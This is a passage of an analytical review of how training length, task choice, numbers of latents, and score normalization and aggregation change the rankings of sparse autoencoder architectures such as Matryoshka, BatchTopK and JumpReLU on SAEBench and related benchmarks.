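Matryoshka ranks first on absorption throughout training, but its lead over BatchTopK grows from 0.026 to 0.230, mostly because BatchTopK gets worse. At a target L0 of 160, the order on SCR also changes. JumpReLU leads by 0.011 after 5 million tokens, which is within the noise, but Matryoshka leads by 0.121 after 500 million.

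A likely reason is that specialized latents take time to form. The latent for female names can't lose "Lily" to a more specific latent until the SAE has learned one for that word. If so, a poor absorption score partly reflects a more developed dictionary, and an architecture that learns slowly gets an undeserved advantage.

Each cell in the table comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The smaller budgets may also mean fewer updates as well as less data. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations fill only about 2,400 such batches, compared with 244,000 for the full budget.

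Matryoshka's two largest published leads are partly due to long training. Comparing a new architecture after a short training run with public SAEs trained on billions of tokens would make the new one look better than it is on both metrics.

Short runs can also make a new method look unusually efficient. Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope on sae-probes at a width of 524k after about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. But their ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.773 after 50 million tokens, almost the same as Gemma Scope's 0.7735, which means much of the saving doesn't depend on BeFOND. BeFOND's token count also excludes the 500 million tokens they used before training to compute a rescaling of the activations.

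#### Which activations the SAEs train on

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random training data with data selected to favour activations far from those already chosen. The selected data raised automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons and usually hurt reconstruction. It also lowered L0. The 65k SAEs with a target L0 of 80 and a budget of 5 million tokens had an actual L0 between 50 and 56. Since a lower L0 often raises interpretability scores by itself, the choice of data may explain only part of the improvement.

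The choice of data can also change the order. With 5 million random tokens, those SAEs scored 0.809 for JumpReLU, 0.785 for BatchTopK and 0.772 for Matryoshka on automated interpretability. With 5 million selected tokens, the order reversed, with Matryoshka at 0.873, BatchTopK at 0.848 and JumpReLU at 0.835. Matryoshka's leads over the other two exceed the 0.016 threshold for evaluation noise, though a different training seed could still change them. SAEBench prevents accidental differences of this kind by using the same data for every architecture, but the ranking may hold only for that type of data.

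### Choosing latents for steering

The best-known dispute about unequal effort is over whether SAEs are useful for steering. The AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ranked SAEs below simple methods such as prompting. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the result depends on which latents the evaluator picks.

A latent can be scored in two ways, both based on the tokens that its decoder direction promotes most strongly when translated directly into the model's vocabulary. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent is turned up. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. An evaluator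 who chooses a latent because its activating examples look right may therefore pick one that responds to a concept but can't make the model write about it.

Later work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) starts with the 300 latents that activate more often on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discards any that barely change the model's output.

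If SAEs steer well with carefully chosen latents, then a failure with a poorly chosen latent doesn't show that SAEs cannot steer. But that success is weaker evidence that SAEs beat the alternatives, because searching for a good latent is a form of tuning. If the evaluator screens hundreds of latents by their effect on the output, the prompting baseline should get a comparable search over prompts. Otherwise the comparison favors SAEs.

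The dispute also provides little evidence about which SAE architecture steers best, because Arad, Mueller and Belinkov tested only the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope. A better selection rule could raise every architecture's scores equally, or it could help architectures with more high-output latents most. Finding out would require applying the same rule to several architectures.

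## The concepts tested and the number of latents allowed

Sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL score an SAE on a few labelled concepts, as a sample of everything it encodes. With one latent per task (k = 1), the 35 tasks in default sparse probing use at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of a 65k SAE. Karvonen and colleagues list this limited coverage among the limitations of SAEBench, since these metrics only work for concepts with reliable labels. The ranking of two SAEs could therefore change if the evaluator picked other concepts or allowed more latents per concept.

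### What SAEBench samples

| Metric | Source of the examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Short biographies, Amazon reviews, European Parliament proceedings, GitHub code, news articles | Profession, product category and sentiment, language, programming language, news topic |
| SCR | Biographies, Amazon reviews | Four pairs of professions with gender as the unwanted cue, four pairs of product categories with sentiment as the unwanted cue |
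| TPP | Biographies, Amazon reviews | Five professions, five product categories |
| Absorption | Words that are a single token | First letter |
| RAVEL | Cities, Nobel laureates | Country, continent and language for cities; country of birth, field and gender for laureates |

Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the biographies and the Amazon reviews. An SAE that happens to represent professions well can score higher on all three, so Matryoshka's five published wins are not independent.

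Most of these concepts are also broad. A profession, a sentiment or a first letter covers thousands of different texts or words, and the Matryoshka design protects latents for broad concepts. Its lead might be smaller on narrow concepts, such as a single phrase. The retuned SAEs on synthetic data provide some evidence against this, because Matryoshka detected the rarest features better than JumpReLU did, but rare features aren't necessarily narrow.

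### A suite of 113 tasks

The sae-probes metric comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which collected 113 yes-or-no tasks. Only seven of them use SAEBench's datasets. Many are about facts, such as whether a historical figure was a politician or which US state a place is in. Another 21 involve detecting a particular phrase in a text, such as "living room" or "blood pressure". Others cover grammar, logical entailment, moral judgement, spam, hate speech, the emotion in a tweet or the type of cancer in a medical paper.

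The study's main question was whether SAEs help with classification at all. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods that use the raw activation, then measured it on test data. They then repeated this with SAE classifiers, which use 16 or 128 latents, added to the options. An SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE option slightly lowered the average test score. It also did not meaningfully help when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. With mislabelled training data, or test data unlike the training data, the SAE classifiers did worse than plain logistic regression.

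Earlier work had found a slight advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues trace some of it to a weak baseline. Their SAE classifier's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when it used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text instead of its value on the last token. But the ordinary classifiers still used only the last token. With an ordinary classifier that could also use every token, the SAE classifier's win rate fell to 8.7%.

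This negative result matters less for ranking SAEs, because the order of their scores can still be informative even if every SAE loses to logistic regression.

The study also compared architectures, using SAEs of width 16k that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each architecture, the researchers averaged the scores over all tasks and took the best result across L0 values. With 16 latents per classifier, newer architectures did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

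This supports Matryoshka less strongly than the published SAEBench ranking does, but it doesn't contradict that ranking. The SAEs were narrower than the 65k ones used for the headline result, the classifiers used 16 latents instead of one, and each architecture could use its best L0. A test for a trend over release dates could also miss a single new architecture that outperforms the rest. Because the scores are averages over tasks, they don't show whether Matryoshka does better on some tasks, such as professions, and worse on others, such as grammar.

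### Why more tasks give steadier rankings

Suppose an evaluator scores two SAEs on T tasks. Let $\bar{d}$ be the average difference between their scores and $s_d$ the standard deviation of that difference from task to task. If the tasks are independent draws from some larger set of concepts, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose one SAE leads by 0.01 on average and $s_d$ is 0.05. With 35 tasks, the standard error is 0.0085, so the lead could easily come from the choice of tasks. With 113 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.0047, and the lead is barely statistically significant at 95% confidence.

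Rerunning an evaluation with new random seeds doesn't measure this uncertainty, because the tasks stay the same. An SAE can have a precise score on 35 tasks and still rank differently on another 35. The formula also underestimates the uncertainty for SAEBench, whose 35 tasks come from only five datasets. If an SAE's results on different professions rise and fall together, the effective number of tasks is closer to five than to 35. The 113 tasks also come in related groups, but there are many more groups.

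The other improvement is cross-validation. Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, and a latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large activations. A fixed penalty can therefore suit some SAEs better than others. For each task, sae-probes tries several penalty strengths on held-out data and keeps the best one. This probably matters less at k = 1, where the classifier is effectively a cutoff on a single latent.

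Chanin's noise measurements mostly show the expected benefit. Going from 35 to 113 independent tasks should by itself reduce the noise from reseeding by a factor of √(113/35), or about 1.8. At k = 1, the standard deviation falls by more than that on three SAEs, from 0.009 to 0.001 on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, from 0.004 to 0.001 on the 16k one and from 0.006 to 0.001 on the GPT-2 SAE. On the Llama-3.1-8B SAE, it stays at 0.003.

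### When the choice of tasks changes the result

The two Gemma Scope SAEs also show that the choice of probing suite can change a conclusion. At k = 1, the 16k SAE scores 0.756 on default sparse probing and the 65k one scores 0.722. This gap is well over the threshold for five runs each, and it suggests that the wider SAE is worse at isolating concepts. On sae-probes, both score 0.763. The tasks may not be the only reason for the different results, because default probing averages each latent over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token.

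SCR could also depend on the mix of concepts. In Chanin's results, the 16k SAE with ten latents deleted scores 0.287 on the full set and 0.208 on the biography half, which implies a score of about 0.37 on the Amazon half. This SAE therefore seems better at separating sentiment from product category than gender from profession. If another SAE had the opposite strengths, the balance between the two datasets would determine which SAE ranked higher.

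#### Tasks that don't test their label

A larger suite doesn't help if its tasks measure the wrong thing. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the single best latent for each task in a 131k Gemma Scope SAE and found several problems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

- One latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of the three news-topic tasks. It can't be a detector for three different topics, and the researchers concluded that it was responding to the length of the text.
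- A latent that fires mostly on full stops had an AUC of 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text. In that dataset, the AI texts more often end in a full stop.
- The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.999 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, so it detects an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

Such flaws raise all the scores together if every SAE has a latent for text length. But an SAE that lacks a clean length latent loses points on news topics for a reason unrelated to news. SAEBench prepares the texts differently, so its versions of the news tasks may not have this flaw.

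Wrong labels can distort a ranking more directly. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, one latent from a 1M-latent SAE matched the models' vote more often than an ordinary classifier trained on the original labels did. An SAE with a good latent for grammar would therefore lose points when it classifies a sentence correctly but the original label is wrong.

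### Words with several meanings

ReLU SAEs usually rank last, but they rank first when the concepts tested are the different meanings of a word. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs distinguish the meanings of words such as "space". They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, they found the latent with the highest activation on the shared word. If it was the same latent in both sentences, they counted this as a prediction of "same meaning".

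Precision is the share of "same" answers that are correct, recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get a "same" answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. These are the results for three SAEs on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, next to a trivial rule that always answers "same" (the precision for ReLU is calculated from its F1 and recall):

| SAE | L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.762 |
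| JumpReLU | 729 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.667 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.655 |
| Always "same" | – | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 |

Minegishi and colleagues rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK last. They conclude that improving the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't necessarily improve how SAEs represent meaning.

JumpReLU ranks above TopK on F1 but well below it on accuracy. JumpReLU gets the same F1 as the trivial rule because it behaves almost exactly like it. Its strongest latent is nearly always the same one, whatever the word means. Since half the pairs are of each kind, its accuracy is about 0.50, the same as guessing, while the TopK SAE's accuracy works out to about 0.67. Even the F1 order isn't stable, because at layer 6 a TopK SAE with k = 192 scores 0.632 and the best JumpReLU SAE scores 0.620.

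ReLU's first place is only slightly better supported. Its precision and recall imply an accuracy of 0.72, but the paper lists 0.66 for what appears to be the same SAE, which is slightly below TopK's accuracy. The SAEs also differ in L0, and all three L0 values are far above the usual range for a model whose activations have only 768 entries. ReLU had the highest 1-sparse probing scores in SAEBench at an L0 above 200, so its good result here may be due more to high L0 than to how well it handles ambiguous words.

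The test also requires deciding how finely to divide meanings. The dataset counts "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth" as the same meaning. A wide SAE with one latent for clearings and another for gaps would get this pair wrong, although many people would call its latents more precise.

### How many latents the classifier may read

Minegishi and colleagues look only at the latent that activates most strongly on a word. They acknowledge that this latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. In k-sparse probing, the evaluator instead selects the latents that best match the concept and has to decide how many to use.

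A larger k nearly always raises the score, but it can also change how SAEs rank. For example, a task might have equal numbers of French and non-French texts. SAE A has one latent that activates on 80% of the French texts and on nothing else. SAE B has two latents that each activate on a different half of the French texts and on nothing else.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at k = 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
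| Accuracy at k = 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Both rankings are valid because the score measures different things at different values of k. At k = 1, it measures whether one latent is enough to detect the concept, which matters to someone who wants to read a latent's description and trust it. At larger k, it measures whether a small group of latents contains the information about the concept. If k were as large as the dictionary, the classifier could use every latent, and the score would mostly measure how much information the SAE keeps.

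The Gemma Scope SAEs show a mild version of this effect. On default sparse probing, the 16k SAE leads the 65k one by 0.034 at k = 1, 0.031 at k = 2 and 0.019 at k = 5. The lead probably shrinks because the wider SAE splits concepts over more latents, so it gains more when the classifier can use several. The same effect may have helped the older architectures in the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used k = 16.

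Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. They found that the advantage of SAEs over PCA grows substantially from k = 1 to k = 5.

In Chanin's panel of four similar Matryoshka variants, the rankings from default sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 were negatively correlated (Spearman −0.4), the most striking published disagreement between values of k. But nine of the 24 possible orders of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much 38% of the time. The training seed also accounted for 71% of the variance at k = 1 and 45% at k = 10. The result is better evidence that default probing can't rank such similar SAEs than that k reverses their true order.

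### How many latents the evaluator deletes

SCR and TPP require a similar choice of N, the number of latents to delete. If N is too small, part of the concept remains, and if it is too large, the deletion also damages other concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested N from 5 to 500 on the 65k Gemma-2-2B SAEs. The relative differences between architectures were consistent from 5 to 50 but not at 500. Matryoshka's lead on SCR therefore depends on N being small, but not on N being exactly 20. They consider 500 latents too many for a person to analyse.

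The averages in Chanin's noise tables show a similar breakdown when comparing widths. Each number is the mean of five runs on a Gemma Scope SAE:

| Metric | Width | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 16k | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| SCR | 65k | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| TPP | 16k | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
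| TPP | 65k | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |

On SCR, the 16k SAE leads clearly up to N = 50, the two are tied within the noise at N = 100, and the 65k SAE leads by 0.049 at N = 500, just above the noise threshold of about 0.044. The 16k SAE also peaks earlier, probably because it spreads gender and sentiment over fewer latents, so further deletions start to remove information about professions and products. On TPP, the 16k SAE has the higher average at every N.

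Karvonen and colleagues present their results at N = 20, while Chanin calls N = 10 canonical. Both values are within the stable range, so the published order of architectures should be much the same at either. But Chanin's verdicts on the "canonical" metrics apply to N = 10, so anyone using them to judge the published ranking should also check his N = 20 results.

### Scores that fall during training

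Chanin also tracked SCR and TPP during training in his panel of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs. He skipped the first 100 million tokens and fitted a straight line to each SAE's scores. The slopes below show the change in score per billion tokens:

| Metric | SAE | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
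| TPP | BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| TPP | Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| TPP | Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.054 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |
| SCR | BatchTopK, k = 50 | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR | BatchTopK, k = 100 | −0.030 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.060 |

(Here k is the SAE's own L0, not the number of latents a classifier may read.)

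TPP rises during training when the evaluator deletes N = 5 or 10 latents, but falls for all four SAEs when N is 50 or more. SCR falls for both BatchTopK SAEs even at N = 10, but falls clearly for the Matryoshka SAEs only when N is 50 or more. The panel of Matryoshka variants is noisier, but its TPP also rises at small N and falls at large N, and its SCR also falls at large N.

A falling score is a warning because most other measures improved during the same training runs, including reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the main RAVEL score. Taken at face value, a falling score means the evaluator should have stopped training early. It can also distort comparisons between SAEs with different amounts of training. At −0.065 per billion tokens, a BatchTopK SAE's SCR score falls by about 0.09 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens, roughly three times the single-run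 noise threshold at N = 10.

Chanin's conclusion that a steadily declining metric must be responding to something other than quality is too strong for SCR at small N. Training directly rewards reconstruction and sparsity, but not keeping each concept in a few latents. As an SAE learns more specialized latents, a general concept such as gender can spread over more of them, and deleting ten then removes less of it. This would explain why SCR at N = 10 fell for BatchTopK but not for Matryoshka. Ghosh and colleagues found the same contrast at N = 20 with separately trained SAEs.

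The decline at larger N is harder to defend. SCR falls there for Matryoshka SAEs too, and deleting 50 latents should still be enough to remove a concept that has spread over a few more of them. TPP scores for the same SAEs rise or fall with training depending on N. Perhaps the most important latents become more specific while the less important ones become less specific, but nobody has tested this.

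The problem remains when N rises from 10 to 20. SCR then falls about twice as steeply for one BatchTopK SAE and at least as steeply for the other, and TPP starts to fall for one of the four SAEs. Anyone who still uses these metrics should compare SAEs that have had the same amount of training and check that they rank in the same order at several values of N between 5 and 50.

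## Normalizing and combining scores

Two evaluators who use the same tasks and number of latents can still rank SAEs differently if they scale and combine the scores differently. A loss recovered score of 0.95 and an SCR score of 0.30 can't be averaged directly because the two scales have different end points.

### What 0 and 1 mean on each metric

Each formula already contains a normalization, or at least implies one, by determining what counts as 0 and what counts as 1:

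| Metric | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The SAE is no better than deleting the activation | The subject model predicts as well as normal |
| SCR | Deleting latents doesn't help the biased classifier | The biased classifier becomes as good as the ideal one |
| TPP | Deleting latents hurts the target classifier no more than the others | Out of reach in practice |
| k-sparse probing | Every answer is wrong (guessing gives about 0.5 on a balanced task) | Every answer is right |

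Any decent SAE scores close to 1 on loss recovered. Suppose again that the subject model's loss is 3 normally and 13 with the activation deleted. Three SAEs that raise the loss to 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5 would score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. The third raises the loss five times as much as the first, but its score is only 0.04 lower.

A milder zero point would spread the scores out. If the evaluator replaced each activation with the average activation instead of zeros, and the loss was 5, the same SAEs would score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. The order is the same, but the gaps are five times as large, which matters when the scores go into an average. Gao and colleagues prefer a different scale, the training compute needed to produce an equally good language model.

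SCR divides the biased classifier's improvement in accuracy by G, the accuracy gap between that classifier and the ideal one. If all SAEs share the same two classifiers, the division can't change their order on any one task, but it magnifies errors. When the accuracy after deletion is off by δ, the score is off by δ/G. The test sets have 1,000 texts, so classifying ten more of them correctly raises the accuracy by 0.01. That raises the score by about 0.03 if the gap is 0.30, and by 0.20 if the gap is 0.05.

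SCR averages eight such tasks, so an improvement counts for more on a task with a small gap. Here is an invented case with two tasks:

| SAE | Improvement on task 1 (gap 0.30) | Improvement on task 2 (gap 0.05) | Average improvement | Average SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.35 |

P improves accuracy more overall, but Q has the higher SCR score because of the second task, where its advantage is 15 texts out of 1,000. Dividing the total improvement by the total gap would rank P first, with a score of 0.37 to Q's 0.24.

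TPP is a raw difference, so it avoids dividing by a small gap. Its maximum is lower, though, because a classifier that falls from 0.95 accuracy to chance loses only 0.45. The formula that Karvonen and colleagues print has its sign reversed, because it subtracts the accuracy before deletion from the accuracy after it. If deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney classifier's accuracy by 0.10 and the others' by 0.01, the printed formula gives −0.09. The published scores are positive, and Chanin describes TPP as the target's drop minus the other classifiers' drop, so the code presumably has the sign right. Anyone who reimplements the printed formula will rank SAEs in reverse order.

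For SCR and TPP, the evaluator adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after deleting the latents, so an SAE isn't penalized for poor reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues left this step out of RAVEL because it often lowered the score by about 0.02. In the RAVEL results of Vafaii and colleagues, the largest gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka is only 0.012. Adding the error back could therefore change which one ranks higher, because SAEs differ in the size of their errors and their scores may not fall by the same amount.

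An evaluator can also subtract the score of a random SAE. This keeps the order and the absolute gaps but makes leads larger in percentage terms. Chanin's 16k Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.858 on 5-sparse probing, against 0.744 for a random SAE with the same L0. Another SAE scoring 0.888 would lead by 3.5% of the raw score, but by 26% of the part above random. On SCR the random SAE scored about zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. Matryoshka's 30–40% lead on SCR and its slim lead on probing are therefore closer than they look in raw percentages. The result also depends on which random SAE is subtracted. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a partly random SAE scored 0.73 on causal editing and the trained one 0.72, so subtraction would leave the trained SAE below zero.

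### Three SAEs, two winners

Take three invented SAEs, with the loss recovered scores from above. The last three columns combine their scores in different ways:

| SAE | Loss recovered | Probing | SCR | Raw mean | Mean rank | Min-max mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.597 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.637 | **1.67** | **0.67** |
| C | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.30 | **0.657** | 2.00 | 0.50 |

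The raw mean picks C. Its lead of 0.10 over B on SCR outweighs its two deficits of 0.02, because SCR scores are more spread out. Mean rank ignores the size of the gaps and picks B, which comes second, first and second. Min-max scaling stretches each metric so that the worst SAE gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

B then scores 0.5, 1 and 0.5, while C scores 0, 0.5 and 1, so B wins again.

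Now add a poor SAE, D, which scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10. The min-max scores become:

| SAE | Loss recovered | Probing | SCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| C | 0.918 | 0.917 | 1.000 | **0.945** |
| D | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

C now ranks first, although B's and C's scores haven't changed. D widens the range of loss recovered from 0.04 to 0.49 and the range of probing from 0.04 to 0.24, so B's leads on those metrics shrink from half of the scale to less than a tenth. D ties for last on SCR, so C's lead there doesn't change.

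The top SAE can also change under the other two methods. With the milder zero point for loss recovered, B overtakes C on the raw mean, 0.597 to 0.590. B still has the best mean rank after D is added, but C would have the best if the original three were instead joined by two SAEs that score 0.25 on SCR and poorly on everything else. Those two would push B from second to fourth on SCR.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find the right latent for a concept, includes a case where one component decided which latent had the higher average. For Portuguese, an agent's latent scored 4 for activation rank, 100 for activation and 89 for steering, an average of 64. The expert's latent scored 100, 100 and 85, an average of 95, even though the agent's latent matched it on activation and scored higher on steering.

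Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*, studied how much irrelevant changes affect benchmark rankings. One example of such a change, given for their software *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), is adding a weak model such as D. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, they found that the more the models' rankings differ between tasks, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to these changes. SAEBench's designers chose its metrics for their diversity, so a combined SAEBench score would probably be unstable.

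Voting theory explains why no method fixes this in general. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics as voters and models as candidates. By Arrow's theorem, no voting rule has every desirable property for all patterns of votes, but some restricted patterns allow a sensible winner. In one such pattern, the candidates lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. A, B and C fit this pattern, and B, the middle one, beats each of the others on two metrics out of three. SAEs of one architecture at different L0 values may fit it too, because interpretability scores are often best at a low L0, reconstruction scores at a high one and probing scores somewhere in between, but different architectures have no obvious order along a line.

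### The benchmark lottery

The choice of which metrics to combine can matter as much as the method of combining them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the average scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three models.

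Other suites had the same problem. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list separately. Leaving out one task could change the overall winner. On Atari games, researchers compare each agent's score with a human's, and the mean depends mostly on a few games where agents score orders of magnitude higher than people. Many papers therefore report the median, which can rank the agents differently.

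*What are the best systems?* (2022) found that the best system depends on how scores are combined. Its own method, which uses only ranks, produced rankings that changed less than those from the mean when tasks were added or dropped.

Matryoshka's win count holds up fairly well under a similar test. SAEBench also has eight metrics, so there are again 70 ways to choose four. In 65 of them, Matryoshka wins at least two of the four metrics in the published 65k results, so no rival can win more. This test counts wins rather than comparing average scores, and it assumes the published wins are correct.

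### Whether to publish a single score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the SAEBench metrics. They argue that users have different priorities, that the metrics differ in scale and noise, and that any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important tradeoffs. The invented example supports their argument, because either B or C can rank first without any change in their scores.

The best argument for an official combined score is that people still have to pick an SAE. Without an official score, they will weigh the metrics informally or use whatever summary is available. For SAEBench, that summary is that Matryoshka wins "5 of 8 metrics". Counting wins is also a way of combining scores, but it gives every metric equal weight regardless of the margin, so a slim lead on sparse probing counts as much as a 30% lead on SCR. In the invented example, A, B and C would tie with one win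 each.

Counting wins also treats the metrics as independent, although sparse probing, SCR and TPP share datasets. Karvonen and colleagues group their metrics into four abilities (concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and disentanglement), and all five of Matryoshka's wins fall under concept detection and disentanglement. If seven equally good architectures competed on eight independent metrics, there would be a 1.6% chance that one of them won five or more, but with four independent abilities there would be a 65% chance that one of them won at least two. The size of Matryoshka's leads on SCR and absorption is better evidence for it than the number of wins.

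*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this kind of redundancy by adjusting the weights. It points out that tasks, unlike voters, have no claim to equal treatment. A simple version would give SCR and TPP one vote between them. Dropping both, as Chanin advises, would change Matryoshka's five wins out of eight to three out of six. It would have two wins if it is only near the top on sparse probing, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it in their post.

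Averaging over a band of L0 values also combines scores, with weights that depend on where each architecture's SAEs fall in the band. Estimating every architecture's score at the same few L0 values before averaging would give all architectures the same weights.

### Alternatives

The simplest alternative is to report each metric separately, with its uncertainty, as Vafaii and colleagues do for SAEBench. Readers can then weigh the metrics by their own priorities, but researchers can still select the favourable ones for a paper's abstract.

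A Pareto front excludes an SAE only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A is better than D on two metrics and equal on the third, so D drops out and min-max scaling picks B again. But an SAE scoring 0.50, 0.50 and 0.31 would stay on the front because of its SCR score, and min-max scaling would then pick C again.

Pareto fronts also become less useful as metrics are added. With seven architectures and eight unrelated metrics, each architecture would have about a 98% chance of being on the front. The method works best when one SAE is clearly ahead on every metric. After Vafaii and colleagues retuned the older architectures on synthetic data, BeFOND still had the highest score on all three measures of feature recovery, so it would rank first under any weighting of those measures. JumpReLU and Matryoshka each beat the other on one measure, so choosing between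 them requires a judgment about which measure matters more. The SAEs also had different L0 targets, and a stricter comparison would count L0 as a fourth measure.

Ranks can be uncertain too. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini study intervals of plausible ranks for language models on MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and find that ranks vary substantially between subjects. Applying this approach to the invented SAEs would remove B's majority over C, because B's 0.02 lead on probing is below the single-run noise threshold of 0.035 for default sparse probing at k = 1. B would still lead on loss recovered and C on SCR, so neither would win overall.

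Someone who needs a single winner can choose the weights in advance to suit the intended use. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a framework for ranking systems this way, by user preferences. A researcher might give SCR most of the weight when removing a concept from a classifier, but favour loss recovered when replacing activations with reconstructions.

The weights mean little without the scaling. If w is the weight on SCR and the weights add up to 1, C beats B on raw scores when

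$$0.10\,w > 0.02\,(1 - w)$$

which means that w is above 1/6. With min-max scaling of the original three SAEs, C needs a weight above 1/2. A weight of 1/3 on each metric sounds neutral, but it picks C in one case and B in the other. An evaluator should therefore fix the scaling along with the weights before seeing any scores, and report how far the weights could move before the winner changed.

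## Why metrics disagree about which autoencoder is better

The choice of weights would matter much less if every metric ranked SAEs in the same order. Chanin tested whether they do on his two panels of four SAEs each by computing the Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of metrics. He left out metrics with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1.

| Panel | Metrics compared | Mean Spearman correlation |
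|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and k = 100 | 30 | +0.44 |
| Four variants of Matryoshka, all at k = 100 | 17 | +0.08 |

He concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different. That may be right, but a low correlation can have causes other than unreliable metrics.

Each setting counts as a separate metric, so SCR with ten latents deleted and SCR with twenty deleted count as two. Including such closely related settings probably raises the averages.

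### How coarse a correlation over four SAEs is

With four SAEs, the Spearman correlation can take only 11 values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.2. A value of +0.4 means the two rankings agree on the order of four of the six pairs of SAEs, and 0 means they agree on three, as expected by chance. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change the correlation by up to 0.6.

Individual correlations are therefore weak evidence. On the Matryoshka variants, SCR with 100 latents deleted has correlations of −0.2 to −0.4 with reconstruction, RAVEL and three other settings of SCR. As with sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10, chance alone often produces correlations this low with four SAEs.

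The averages are steadier because 30 metrics form 435 pairs and 17 form 136. But all the pairs in a panel compare rankings of the same four SAEs, and the second average uses only one of the three training seeds. A different set of four SAEs could give a noticeably different average.

### Three explanations

Low agreement could arise in at least three ways, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
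|---|---|---|
| The metrics measure different qualities | Score each SAE many times and average | The correlation stays low |
| Noise hides real agreement | Score each SAE many times and average | The correlation rises |
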